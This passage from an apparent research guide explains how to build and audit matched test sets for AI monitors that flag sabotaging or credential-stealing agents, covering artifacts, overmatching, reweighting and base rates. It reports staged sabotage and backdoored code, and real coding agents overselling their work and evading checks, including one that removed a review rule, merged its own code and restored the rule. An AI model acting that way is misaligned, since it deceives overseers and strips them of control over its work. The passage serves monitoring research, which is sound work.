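Kucukkurt and Elasky tested six monitors. The last column below shows the highest false-positive rate each monitor could have had if the twelve discarded runs had been kept instead of replaced.

| Monitor | Attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | False-positive rate | Highest possible rate without screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 472 (85.8%) | 13 | 2.4% | 4.6% |
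| GPT 5.6 Luna | 507 (92.5%) | 173 | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 473 (86.0%) | 112 | 20.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 336 (61.1%) | 65 | 11.8% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 267 (48.5%) | 17 | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 81 (14.7%) | 42 | 7.6% | 9.8% |

Qwen3.8 27B caught one more attack than Kimi K3 but raised more than eight times as many false alarms. Luna caught the most attacks. It might look better at a stricter threshold, but the published results cover only one threshold per monitor.

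Screening matters most for the monitors with few false alarms. It makes little difference to Luna's rate, but it could have nearly halved Kimi K3's. Sampling error alone gives Kimi K3's 2.4% a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 4.0%, so the possible effect of discarding twelve runs is larger than the uncertainty that a reader would normally see. (This interval treats runs on the same task as independent, which they may not be.)

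The attack and benign runs stay matched only if people use them together. Redwood Research's *Public run IDs*, a page of its monitor leaderboard, lists the same 550 benign runs alongside all 2,644 attacks. Some of those attacks came from Claude Opus 4.6, so the attack and benign runs no longer match on model or on number of runs per task. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured detection on 1,037 MonitoringBench attacks but set their thresholds on 620 benign runs from another source.

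### A procedure for a new set

Suppose a company wants to test a monitor meant to catch its server agents stealing credentials. The steps below are in this order because earlier decisions constrain later ones.

1. State the question. The company should write down what counts as theft, which agents the monitor will watch, what the monitor will see, and how many false alarms its staff can investigate. METR, for example, judged that its reviewers could handle a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the runs in which an agent exploited a loophole in its task and 78% of those in which it deliberately underperformed. The company should also decide in advance how it will set the threshold. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold to suit the results makes a test look better than it is, especially in small studies.

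2. List the features. For each thing the monitor can see, the company should ask why it might differ between the halves and decide whether it is context, an artifact or a consequence of theft. Context should match, artifacts should go, and consequences should stay free. The list should cover the raw files as well as the story they tell, because people skim over argument names, closing steps and missing reasoning. A few trial transcripts from each half will reveal many of these differences before the company has paid for hundreds.

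3. Fix the generation procedure. This includes the model, the software version, the tools, the step limit, the rule for when a run ends, and any editing. METR used a language model to remove phrases such as "I'm supposed to sabotage this task", and it passed every reasoning trace through the same editor, including those from unprompted runs. A check of a hundred runs found no incorrect edits. This equalizes any accidental rewording by the editor. It can't equalize the deliberate changes, which occur only where an agent mentioned its instructions, so avoiding the need for edits is still better.

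4. Generate both halves together. If the company alternates between theft runs and honest runs, a software update in the middle will affect both. If it has to reuse old attacks, it should first reproduce the old setup and confirm that new transcripts have the same format. It also needs enough honest runs for the false-positive rate it cares about. Even a monitor with no false alarms in 550 runs could have a true rate of about 0.5%.

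5. Label the transcripts by what happened, without looking at any monitor's score. The company has to decide whether a failed attempt counts. METR counts attempts, while MonitoringBench keeps only successes. Unclear cases should have their own label. Presuming that unprompted runs are benign is cheap but can be costly later. METR estimates that 6% of its 8,229 unreviewed runs have the wrong label, so a perfect monitor that flagged all the mislabeled ones would seem to have a false-positive rate of 6%. METR reports its monitors' results only on the runs that people reviewed.

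6. Pair the transcripts, either one to one or by balancing the numbers within each task. The company should store the pairing with the data, so that later users can compare partners and keep them together. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, recommend this for matched medical data. When researchers split the data for training and testing, both members of a pair should go into the same part, and when they resample it to estimate uncertainty, they should draw whole pairs.

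7. Record every exclusion, with the reason and the half it came from. Medical journals have a standard format for this. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* asks for a flowchart that shows unclear results, missing data and departures from the plan, based on a template from the general standard for diagnostic studies, Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*. Such a chart for MonitoringBenchHonest would show the twelve replaced runs. It would also show that Luna's results cover only 548 attacks and 549 benign runs, and Kimi K3's only 547 benign runs, gaps that a reader can find now only by adding up the columns.

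8. Keep the unmatched pool, meaning all the honest transcripts from which the company chose the benign half, along with the features it matched on. If it knows how likely each transcript was to be chosen, it can undo the effect of matching on the benign half by giving each one a weight of one divided by that probability.

Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues tested this kind of weighting on a model that predicts breast cancer. In a full group of 4,377 women, of whom 163 developed cancer within ten years, the model scored 0.65 on a version of the AUROC for events over time. In repeated samples of 163 women with cancer and 163 without, its average score was 0.61 without weights and 0.65 with them. Matching on a feature related to the model's predictions made the unweighted figures worse, but the weights corrected those too. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* reports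 similar agreement between samples and the full group for patients with suspected blood clots.

Suppose the company's pool has 1,000 honest transcripts from password resets and 9,000 from routine backups, and the matched set uses 100 of each. The monitor flags 8 of the password resets and 1 of the backups, so the false-positive rate in the matched set is 4.5%. Each password reset represents 10 transcripts in the pool and each backup represents 90, so the weighted rate is (8 × 10 + 1 × 90)/10,000, or 1.7%.

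The pool should come from real work if possible. *SWE-BENIGN*, for example, is a set of 4,000 benign actions drawn uniformly from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to measure false alarms. It contains single actions, so it suits monitors that judge one action at a time. Whatever the source, the company should keep clumsy runs in the pool, because runs that screening always removes have no chance of being chosen, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

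## How can a finished set be checked for artifacts and for overmatching?

Even a carefully built set can contain an unnoticed marker or lack evidence that was removed during matching. To look for markers, an evaluator can train a simple classifier on only surface features, such as length, word counts and tool counts. If the classifier can tell the halves apart, the set may contain an artifact. To look for overmatching, the evaluator can give a capable judge the instructions that the misbehaving agent received. If even this judge can't tell the halves apart, the evidence may be missing.

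### Surface classifiers

A logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, is usually enough. The evaluator puts all the transcripts from a task in either the training set or the test set. If partners are separated, a classifier that trains on the sabotage transcript from a database task may learn to link words about databases with sabotage and then give the benign partner a high score. Errors like this push the AUROC below 0.5 and can hide a real artifact.

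Debsarkar and Nahata (2026), in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, tested a widely used collection of short programs this way. People wrote the honest programs, and language models wrote the ones with a backdoor, which is code that passes the tests but gives a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.806. To estimate what chance alone would produce, the researchers repeated the test 1,000 times with shuffled labels, and 95% of the results were below 0.541.

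Another researcher had used 24 language models as monitors on the same programs. Their median score was 0.610, and 20 of them scored lower than the word counter. The comparison somewhat favors the word counter, because it had trained on other programs from the collection and the monitors hadn't. But it shows how high a score is possible without finding any backdoors.

A second classifier used only the problem's difficulty, number of test cases and description length, and none of the code, yet it had an AUROC of 0.766. This happened because of how the programs were chosen. A problem supplied a backdoored program if the attack on it had worked, and often an honest one if the attack had failed. Attacks work more easily on problems with few tests, so the backdoored programs came from problems with 21 test cases on average, compared with 39 for the honest ones. This classifier scores exactly 0.5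 when both halves of the set contain the same problems.

But matching on task and author doesn't remove every difference. Debsarkar and Nahata also checked five collections of agent transcripts in which the same three models wrote both halves. In four of them, character count alone separated the halves within each task, with an AUROC of up to 0.802.

### Artifact or consequence?

If a surface classifier beats chance, the two halves of the set differ, but the misbehavior may have caused the difference. The attacks in *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* took 2.6 more steps on average than the benign runs. If the step counts in each half had a standard deviation of 8, a classifier given only the step count would have an AUROC of about 0.59. With 550 transcripts in each half, that is clearly above chance, but the sabotage may account for most of the extra steps.

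Something similar happens in TruthfulQA, a test in which models choose between a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used six features, such as length and hedging, to separate the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.715. The count of negative words mattered most, and without it the AUROC fell to 0.641. But Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often the right one, because the questions are about popular misconceptions.

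They then removed the pairs that contributed most to the difference, until 476 remained and the AUROC was 0.528. In a monitor test, pruning like this could remove detectable misbehavior along with the artifacts.

It is better to find out where the difference comes from, for example by training the surface classifier only on the part of each transcript before the misbehavior starts. The misbehavior can't have caused differences that were already there, although a plan to misbehave could have. A difference in tool labels at that stage is almost certainly an artifact, while a difference in which files the agent opened may be evidence of the plan.

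Failed attempts at misbehavior can also help reveal artifacts. Debsarkar and Nahata's word counter ranked the backdoored program above its honest partner in 93.5% of pairs when the backdoor worked, and in 87.9% when the backdoor never triggered. So its ranking barely depended on whether the program could do harm. That suggests an artifact but doesn't prove one, because a failed backdoor still contains the code for a special case. The words most predictive of a backdoor were "and", "if" and "==", which any added special case would use.

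More direct evidence comes from changing who wrote each half. Debsarkar and Nahata had Claude Sonnet 5 write new honest and backdoored programs for 99 of the problems, then tried every combination of original and new halves. They also used Sonnet 5 as a monitor.

| Author of the honest programs | Author of the backdoored programs | AUROC of the word counter | AUROC of the Sonnet 5 monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
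| People | Older models | 0.789 | 0.944 |
| Sonnet 5 | Older models | 0.905 | 0.966 |
| People | Sonnet 5 | 0.953 | 0.755 |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 0.749 | 0.819 |

The word counter did best on the two new combinations with different authors, so it was at least partly detecting authorship. But it still had an AUROC of 0.749 when Sonnet 5 wrote everything. Some of this remaining signal came from the prompts. In a larger sample, Sonnet 5 used a particular program layout in 67% of its backdoored programs and 38.5% of its honest ones. When the researchers requested the honest programs with the attack prompt, minus the request for a flaw, the word counter's AUROC fell to 0.693.

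### Does the monitor use the artifact?

Finding an artifact in the set doesn't show that a particular monitor relies on it. In the table above, the Sonnet 5 monitor's score depends mainly on who wrote the backdoors and changes little when the honest programs have a new author. Its decisions on the pairs that Sonnet 5 wrote were also almost unrelated to the word counter's.

An evaluator can directly test whether a monitor relies on an artifact by changing only that artifact. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) did this with detectors meant to distinguish human-written scientific abstracts from machine-written ones. In several collections, the human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their original files, while the machine-written abstracts were single blocks of text. In one collection, searching for double spaces distinguished the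 two with 99% accuracy.

The researchers gave machine-written abstracts human-style line breaks and spacing without changing any words. As a placebo, they reformatted the same abstracts in the usual machine style. On three of the collections, the human-style formatting reversed 42% to 58% of one public detector's correct decisions, beyond the placebo's effect. Another detector's average score hardly changed. How much this artifact distorts a test therefore depends on the detector.

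The method would work on MonitoringBench's "cmd" and "command" labels. An evaluator could give some benign runs the attackers' label, give others a third label with the same meaning, and see whether only the attackers' label raises the suspicion scores.

### The informed judge

An informed judge reads one transcript at a time and is told the goal that the misbehaving agent received. For example, the evaluator might tell the judge that the agent may have had secret instructions to send an API key to an outside server, and ask whether the agent followed them. The judge gets the same description for both transcripts in a pair. It has to cite the steps that support its answer, because otherwise it could answer correctly by noticing an artifact.

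The description should give the agent's goal but leave out how the agent pursued it. If the judge knows which line of which file to check, it only has to look there. Its success then shows that the transcripts differ at that line, but not that a monitor could have recognized the difference as misbehavior.

A judge may fail because matching removed the evidence, the misbehavior never left a visible trace, the labels are wrong, or the judge isn't good enough. Trying the judge on a few blatant cases first helps to rule out a weak judge.

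Kucukkurt and Elasky came close to this test when they screened the benign half of MonitoringBenchHonest with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was told the sabotage goals. It gave only 12 runs a score of 7 or more. They don't report its scores for the attacks. If most of the attacks scored above 7, the set would almost certainly not be badly overmatched. The 78 attacks that Kimi K3 missed would be the most useful to check, because monitors' ordinary scores can't show whether those attacks contain any evidence of sabotage.

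The results of the two tests can combine in four ways.

| | The informed judge separates the halves | The informed judge can't separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Surface classifier near 0.5 | The set contains evidence and no obvious artifact. A monitor that does badly is probably a weak monitor. | The set may be overmatched, the misbehavior may be invisible in the transcripts, or the labels may be wrong. |
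| Surface classifier well above 0.5 | The set contains evidence and perhaps a shortcut. The evaluator should find out whether the difference is an artifact or a consequence. | Monitors that do well are probably using an artifact. The set needs rebuilding. |

The top left result is the best one, but it doesn't guarantee that the set is free of artifacts and overmatching. A surface classifier finds only artifacts that its features can express, and a probe might use other artifacts in the activations. An informed judge can also succeed after matching has removed half of the evidence, if the other half is enough.

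### The ladder test

Partial overmatching is easier to see when the evaluator adds the matching requirements one at a time. The evaluator first scores a monitor on the misbehaving transcripts and a random sample of benign ones, then replaces the benign sample with one matched on task, then with one matched on task and format, and so on. The misbehaving transcripts stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the benign ones. The hip-fracture study added matching requirements in this way, and its scores dropped most when the researchers matched on patients' symptoms and then on hospital variables.

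Running the informed judge at each step makes the results easier to interpret. In the invented example below, the AUROCs are within-pair in every row after the first.

| Benign transcripts | Monitor | Informed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the pool | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Matched on task | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Also matched on tool format | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Also matched on number of file transfers | 0.65 | 0.75 |

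Matching on format lowers the monitor's score but not the judge's, which suggests that the monitor had been using an artifact. Matching on file transfers lowers both scores, so it has probably removed evidence of the theft, and the evaluator should drop that requirement. A fall in the monitor's score alone is harder to interpret than a fall in both, because the monitor may have lost a genuine clue that the judge didn't need.

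The order of the matching steps also affects how important each one looks. If long transcripts tend to come from one task, matching on task will remove part of the effect of length, so matching on length afterward will look less important than it is. Trying a second order will show which results depend on the order.

A study of models' confidence includes a simple comparison between a pooled set of prompts and a narrower one. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their own answers were to be true, and treated low ratings as a sign of deception. The AUROC was as high as 0.99 when answers from all prompts were pooled, including prompts that told the model to answer falsely. It was 0.72 to 0.88 for two models when only answers to prompts without that instruction were included. Asad and colleagues say that the pooled figure may partly reflect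 differences between the prompts. However, the narrower set also replaced instructed lies with unprompted ones, so some of the fall may be due to harder cases.

Debsarkar and Nahata's experiment shows that changing two things at once can mislead. When Sonnet 5 rewrote both the honest and the backdoored programs, its AUROC as a monitor fell from 0.944 to 0.819. Replacing only the honest programs slightly raised the score, so the fall must have come from the new backdoors, even though it looked like the loss of an authorship shortcut.

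The apparent shortcut was largely a labeling problem, because many of those backdoors were not real. Some, for example, gave a supposedly wrong answer only on an input that the problem's rules forbid, where no answer can be wrong. The researchers rejected 40 of Sonnet 5's 99 backdoors and 14 of the older models'. On the 54 problems where both backdoors were real, with honest programs written by people, the monitor scored 0.958 against the older models and 0.904 against Sonnet 5.

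### Were the auditors' transcripts too closely matched?

Overmatching is most in question when scores are low, and the human auditors in the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues scored among the lowest. One researcher produced all 22 of the study's transcripts, which cover ten research questions. Six questions have one benign and one sabotaged transcript, three have one benign and two sabotaged, and one has only a benign transcript.

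Twenty-five auditors did 104 audits, 55 of sabotaged transcripts and 49 of benign ones. They had the final report, the code, logs of the work and two audits by an AI, and they could use other AI tools and run their own experiments. They knew that each transcript had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. No auditor saw two transcripts about the same question, so none could compare matched transcripts.

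After 90 minutes, the median auditor gave a 54% chance of sabotage to the sabotaged transcripts and 40% to the benign ones. The AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after 60 and 0.59 after 90. That small improvement may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.13 to 0.24.

The auditors mostly failed to identify the sabotage. The sabotaged transcripts contained 33 acts of sabotage, which gave the auditors 155 chances to identify one. They fully identified the act 27 times, partly identified it 14 times and missed it 114 times. Many of the acts were poor choices of method, with no faulty code to find. In one experiment, the honest version used data from a second model with a suitable prompt to plant a hidden political bias in a model. The saboteur left that method out, tested only a weaker one, and concluded that the attack didn't work. Three of the four auditors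 missed the omission.

Auditors who found a flaw didn't always suspect sabotage. One correctly identified the main sabotage in another transcript but still put the chance of sabotage below 50%. Shenoy and colleagues explain that honest research also contains errors, dead ends and questionable choices. The amount of material also made the job harder. One of the acts that auditors found most often was a training setting that was much too low. The saboteur carelessly exposed it by trying other settings late in the work and recording that they performed better.

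Several facts suggest that the set is hard rather than overmatched. The transcripts in a pair share context, such as the researcher and the question, but their methods, code and conclusions could differ. Three language models rated how far each sabotaged report's conclusions differed from those of its benign partner, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the averages ranged from 5.3 to 8.9. Of the 33 acts of sabotage, 20 were fully identified by at least one human or AI auditor, so the transcripts must have contained evidence of those 20. The best AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73, though their lead over the humans is within the margin of error.

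The comparison of reports is weaker evidence than it may seem. The models saw both reports, but an auditor saw only one. A wrong conclusion looks suspicious only to someone who has an idea of the right one, and researchers who tried to predict the results of six of the honest experiments were fully correct only about 40% of the time.

Five of the 17 most important acts went undetected by every human and AI auditor. An informed judge could help show whether those transcripts contain any evidence. But a judge that knew the saboteur wanted to make an attack look ineffective could pick out the sabotaged report just by reading the conclusion, so it should be required to find a flaw in the work that explains the conclusion.

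The 0.59 may also understate the auditors' skill, because it compares audits of different questions by different people. Some questions probably look more suspicious than others, and some auditors probably give higher numbers. Comparing audits of the same question, and adjusting for each auditor's habits, would reduce the noise from both. On balance the evidence favors a hard set, but the 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77 is consistent with auditors who are guessing and with auditors who are moderately good.

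### Counting pairs and tasks properly

That interval is wide because the 104 audits aren't independent. A standard formula that assumes independence would give an interval of about 0.48 to 0.70. Shenoy and colleagues instead drew ten experiments at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and kept all the transcripts and audits from each. They recalculated the AUROC for each of 4,000 such draws, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 0.46 to 0.71. When they also resampled the auditors, because most had judged several transcripts, the interval widened to 0.37 to 0.77.

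The same method, called a bootstrap, also works for monitor tests. If tasks have several pairs, the evaluator should resample whole tasks instead of individual pairs, because a monitor that misclassifies one attack on a task will probably misclassify others.

Treating the two members of a pair as unrelated can make results look either more or less certain than they are. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (2019) reanalyzed economics experiments that had assigned treatments within pairs. In one group of analyses, the number of statistically significant effects fell from 162 to 109 once the calculation accounted for the pairs. In another, the number rose from 31 to 36.

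To see how much information a set contains, an evaluator can calculate its design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), with an average of *m* items per cluster and a correlation of *r* between items in the same cluster,

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\,r.$$

MonitoringBenchHonest has 550 pairs on 116 tasks, or about 4.74 pairs per task. If the results of pairs on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3.74 × 0.3, or about 2.12. The set then has as much information as about 259 independent pairs (550/2.12), and its confidence intervals should be about 46% wider than if all 550 pairs were independent.

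The 0.3 is only an assumption. With a correlation of 0.1, the set would carry as much information as about 400 independent pairs, and with a correlation of 0.6, about 170. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that uncorrelated items all count separately, while a cluster of perfectly correlated items counts as one. Even tiny correlations matter when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics* compared models on a test with about 859 questions per subject and found a median design effect of 1.88, even though the median correlation was 0.001.

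A correlation of 0.3 would widen the 95% interval for Kimi K3's 2.4% false-positive rate from 1.4–4.0% to about 1.1–5.0%. Some clustering is likely, since nine of the twelve runs that Kucukkurt and Elasky screened out came from only five tasks.

Comparing two monitors on the same transcripts calls for another method, McNemar's test, which uses only the transcripts on which they disagree. If the first monitor alone flags *b* of them and the second alone flags *c*, the test statistic is

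$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Values of the statistic above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Kimi K3 caught 472 of the 550 attacks, and a hypothetical rival catches 490. If the rival alone catches 28 attacks and Kimi K3 alone catches 10, the statistic is 18²/38, or 8.5, and the rival is very probably better. If the rival alone catches 78 and Kimi K3 alone catches 60, the totals are the same, but the statistic is 18²/138, or 2.3, and the difference could easily be luck.

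Published totals, like those for MonitoringBenchHonest, aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so evaluators should release each monitor's score for every transcript. The test also works for a single monitor on one-to-one pairs, where *b* is the number of pairs in which the monitor flags only the misbehaving transcript and *c* is the number in which it flags only the benign one.

McNemar's test assumes that disagreements between the monitors are independent, but those from several pairs on the same task may not be. An evaluator can allow for this by randomly choosing tasks, swapping the two monitors' results on every pair in those tasks, recalculating *b* − *c*, and repeating this thousands of times. If the swaps rarely produce a difference as large as the observed one, the observed difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

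## What does a score on a matched set say about deployment?

A matched set can pass every check for artifacts and overmatching and still give the wrong false-positive rate for deployment. Its benign transcripts come from the tasks on which evaluators staged misbehavior, and they often resemble the misbehaving transcripts in other ways. Most transcripts from a company's agents look nothing like these. In the earlier example with unnecessary files, a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary benign transcripts flagged 28% of the matched ones.

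Cancer screening studies have the same problem. Brenner, Altenhofen and Tao warned in 2013 that matching healthy controls to patients by age and sex can bias estimates of a test's specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears (one minus the false-positive rate). Suppose a test gives false alarms to 4% of healthy people under 65 and 8% of older ones. If 70% of the healthy people invited for screening are under 65, the false-positive rate is 5.2%. If 80% of the cancer patients are over 65 and the controls are matched to them, the study will report 7.2%. If the test instead gave more false alarms to younger people, the study would understate its false-positive rate.

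### Reweighting by task

The correction works like the earlier weighting of password resets and backups. It averages the false-positive rates for the different kinds of task, using each task's share of deployment traffic:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{deployment}}=\sum_z v_z\,\text{FPR}_z.$$

Here $v_z$ is the share of benign traffic that comes from tasks of kind *z*. (The covariate-adjusted ROC curve takes its weights from the misbehaving transcripts instead, so it doesn't estimate this rate.)

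Suppose a monitor flags 1% of benign transcripts from file editing and 20% from credential administration. A matched set with equal numbers of each gives a false-positive rate of 10.5%. If a company's benign traffic is 95% file editing and 5% credential administration, the rate in deployment is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. Credential administration produces just over half of those false alarms, so the company might set a higher flagging threshold for it. For a company whose agents mostly manage credentials, 10.5% would underestimate the false-positive rate.

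The calculation requires a count of each kind of task in the logs and enough benign test transcripts of each kind. The counts are usually easy to get, but a matched set often has too few transcripts of the common kinds. With 275 benign transcripts from each task, the 1% rate for file editing is based on about three false alarms. Sampling error in that rate accounts for about 96% of the variance in the 1.95% estimate. Adding a few hundred file-editing transcripts would therefore reduce the variance far more than adding the same number from credential administration.

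Reweighting can't correct for a kind of task that the test leaves out. If 30% of traffic is customer email and the test has none, the overall false-positive rate could be almost 30 percentage points higher than the estimate from the test.

Weighting also fails when benign transcripts of the same kind differ between the test and deployment. For example, the credential transcripts in the test may all involve opening a password file, while only one in ten does in real traffic. The evaluator could weight by that feature too, but ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, and most would have no transcripts. *Biomarker evaluation under imperfect nested case-control design* describes this difficulty in medical studies. Researchers can calculate each person's chance of selection from the study's design or estimate it from the data, but in practice neither works well, partly because there are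 too many combinations.

Unfamiliar text can also raise a detector's false-positive rate, as it did in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Weights from last year's logs won't reveal such a change.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a correct false-positive rate doesn't show how many alarms will be real. That also depends on the base rate, the share of transcripts that contain misbehavior. With a base rate of π, the share of alarms that are real, called the positive predictive value, is

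$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

On MonitoringBenchHonest, Kimi K3 had a true-positive rate of 85.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.4%. The table shows what those rates would mean for 100,000 transcripts.

| Base rate | Misbehavior caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 42,900 | 1,200 | 97% |
| 1% | 858 | 2,376 | 27% |
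| 0.1% | 86 | 2,398 | 3% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers would investigate about 28 false alarms for each real case. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms in testing, the test would need about 3,500 benign transcripts to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low.

Sampling error matters too. The 95% interval for Kimi K3's false-positive rate runs from 1.4% to 4.0%, so at a base rate of 1%, the share of alarms that are real could be from 18% to 38%.

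Running monitors in sequence helps because each one raises the base rate of misbehavior for the next. If Kimi K3 passed the transcripts it flagged to a more expensive monitor, about 3% of those transcripts would contain misbehavior, compared with 0.1% of all traffic. But the benign ones would all have looked suspicious enough for Kimi K3 to flag, so a matched benign half is a better guide to the later monitors' false-positive rates than to the first one's.

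Monitors that report a probability of misbehavior need the same care. In their full group of women, Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues found 1.69 times as many breast cancers as their model predicted. The ratio rose to 18.38 in samples where half the women had cancer, because the researchers had selected so many patients. Weighting the women by their chance of selection brought it back to 1.68. Without such weights, a monitor that correctly gave most transcripts a 0.1% chance of misbehavior would seem to badly underestimate the risk when tested on a balanced set.

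### Natural cases in coding sessions

Estimating a base rate requires looking for misbehavior in real logs. Transluce did this in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), using 8,600 coding agent sessions from its own work and a public collection called SWE-chat. A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the sessions for two behaviors. "Overselling" means making the work sound more complete or better tested than the record supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission. Cases counted as severe if they were flagrant or had serious consequences. In one, an agent removed the rule requiring a reviewer's approval, merged its own code and then restored the rule.

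| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

A company can't safely use a base rate from someone else's logs, because these two sources differ so much. Even within SWE-chat, one user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions may have contained explicit rules about code review, which would have given the agents more rules to break. Many other sessions required no review, so the agents had none to evade.

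The definition of misbehavior matters just as much. A monitor that flagged every instance of overselling in SWE-chat, and nothing else, would flag more than a third of the sessions, but only about 5% of its alarms would be for severe cases. Whether the rest are false alarms depends on what the company wants to catch.

Natural cases are common enough for some tests. Collecting 100 severe cases of overselling would take about 5,600 sessions at SWE-chat's rate, or about 100,000 at the rate in Transluce's own work. But these agents were mostly cutting corners, and Transluce attributes much of the severe monitor evasion to overeagerness. Evaluators who want to test for deliberate sabotage will still have to stage most cases.

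The rates are also uncertain. The team focused on removing wrongly flagged severe cases and counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, so some real cases must be missing. The judge also had trouble with lies of omission, such as calling code ready to merge when the required review never happened, because spotting them meant checking the whole transcript.

### Sampling from real logs

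Medical researchers have several ways to study a small, informative sample while keeping track of how it relates to the population. One design from 2008 is PRoBE (prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation). Researchers enroll people from the population that will use a test and store their blood before anyone knows who will fall ill. Later, they randomly choose some people who fell ill and some who did not, and the laboratory tests their samples without knowing which is which.

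A company could do the same by saving a random sample of agent sessions as they happen, along with the activations if it wants to test probes. Reviewers would label the sessions without seeing any monitor's score, and the company would then run the monitors without giving them the labels. Sessions with and without misbehavior would come from the same software and the same stream of work, so an artifact like the "cmd" label would be very unlikely. The main difficulty would be finding enough misbehavior in a random sample.

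PRoBE also requires researchers to decide in advance what performance would be good enough. For ovarian cancer screening, its designers suggest that a true-positive rate of only 20% might be acceptable if the false-positive rate is at most 2% and the test finds the cancers at least a year early. A company that monitors huge numbers of routine sessions might also accept a low true-positive rate to keep its false-positive rate low.

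#### Two-stage estimation

PRoBE's designers advise against matching in many settings, partly because it prevents researchers from directly measuring how much a new marker adds to known risk factors. Bansal and Pepe (2013), in *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case-control designs*, recover this information by combining the matched sample with the larger group it came from. Let *X* be what is already known about a transcript, such as its task, and *Y* the monitor's score. In terms of odds, their estimate is

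$$\text{odds}(X,Y)=\text{odds}_{\text{matched}}(X,Y)\times\frac{\text{odds}_{\text{population}}(X)}{\text{odds}_{\text{matched}}(X)}.$$

For example, suppose a matched set has equal numbers of misbehaving and benign transcripts from credential administration, so the matched odds for that task are 1. Among transcripts that score above 8, misbehaving ones outnumber benign ones by 20 to 1, so about 95% are misbehaving. If one in 1,000 real credential sessions contains theft, the odds of theft in a session that scores above 8 are 20 × 1/999, or about 0.02, which is a probability of about 2%.

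This could help the company that wanted to know whether an expensive monitor was worth adding to a script that counts files, because it restores the script's information, which matching had removed. In Bansal and Pepe's simulations, once such information was restored, matching made estimates of most measures of improvement more precise and some less precise. The benefit shrank as the number of controls per case grew.

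The method assumes that, for a given task, the monitor's scores follow the same pattern in the matched set as in the population. This is reasonable when both halves come from the same logs, but much less safe when the misbehaving half is staged, because any artifact in that half then counts as evidence of real misbehavior.

#### Risk-matched sampling

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment*, match on a single risk score instead of many features. They predict each person's risk of disease from information that is cheap to collect, then divide people into three bands, each containing a third of the patients. Within each band they select patients and healthy people at random. Healthy people at high risk are heavily overrepresented, but weighting can correct for this because everyone has a known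 chance of selection. Under ordinary matching, a healthy person who resembles no patient may have no chance of being selected.

The team tried the design on 1,998 Taiwanese patients with precancerous mouth lesions, about 3.2% of whom developed cancer. Estimates based on biopsy scores from only 280 or 500 of the patients were generally similar to those from the whole group, though less precise.

Most of the gain in the AUROC's precision, however, came from adjusting the weights until the sample reproduced the cheap model's AUROC in the full group, not from risk matching. In one simulation, this adjustment cut the variance of the AUROC by a factor of about 4.5 compared with ordinary case-control sampling. The gain was almost the same when the researchers sampled each band in proportion to its size.

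With agent logs, the medical problem is also reversed. Zhang and colleagues know who developed the disease and want to save money on an expensive measurement. A company can score every session with a cheap monitor, but it doesn't know which ones contain misbehavior, so it can't choose sessions by outcome. It can still divide them into bands by the monitor's score and have people review a random sample from each. Here is an invented example with 100,000 sessions.

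| Cheap monitor's score | Sessions | Reviewed | Misbehavior found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 200 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 90 |
| Low | 90,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated base rate is 290 in 100,000, or 0.29%, and a monitor that flagged only the high band would seem to catch 69% of the misbehavior. But finding no misbehavior in 300 low-scoring sessions is consistent with a rate of up to 1% among all low-scoring sessions, which would mean about 900 more cases. The monitor would then catch only 17%. Most of the uncertainty is in the low-scoring sessions, so reviewing more of them would reduce it more than reviewing more of the high band.

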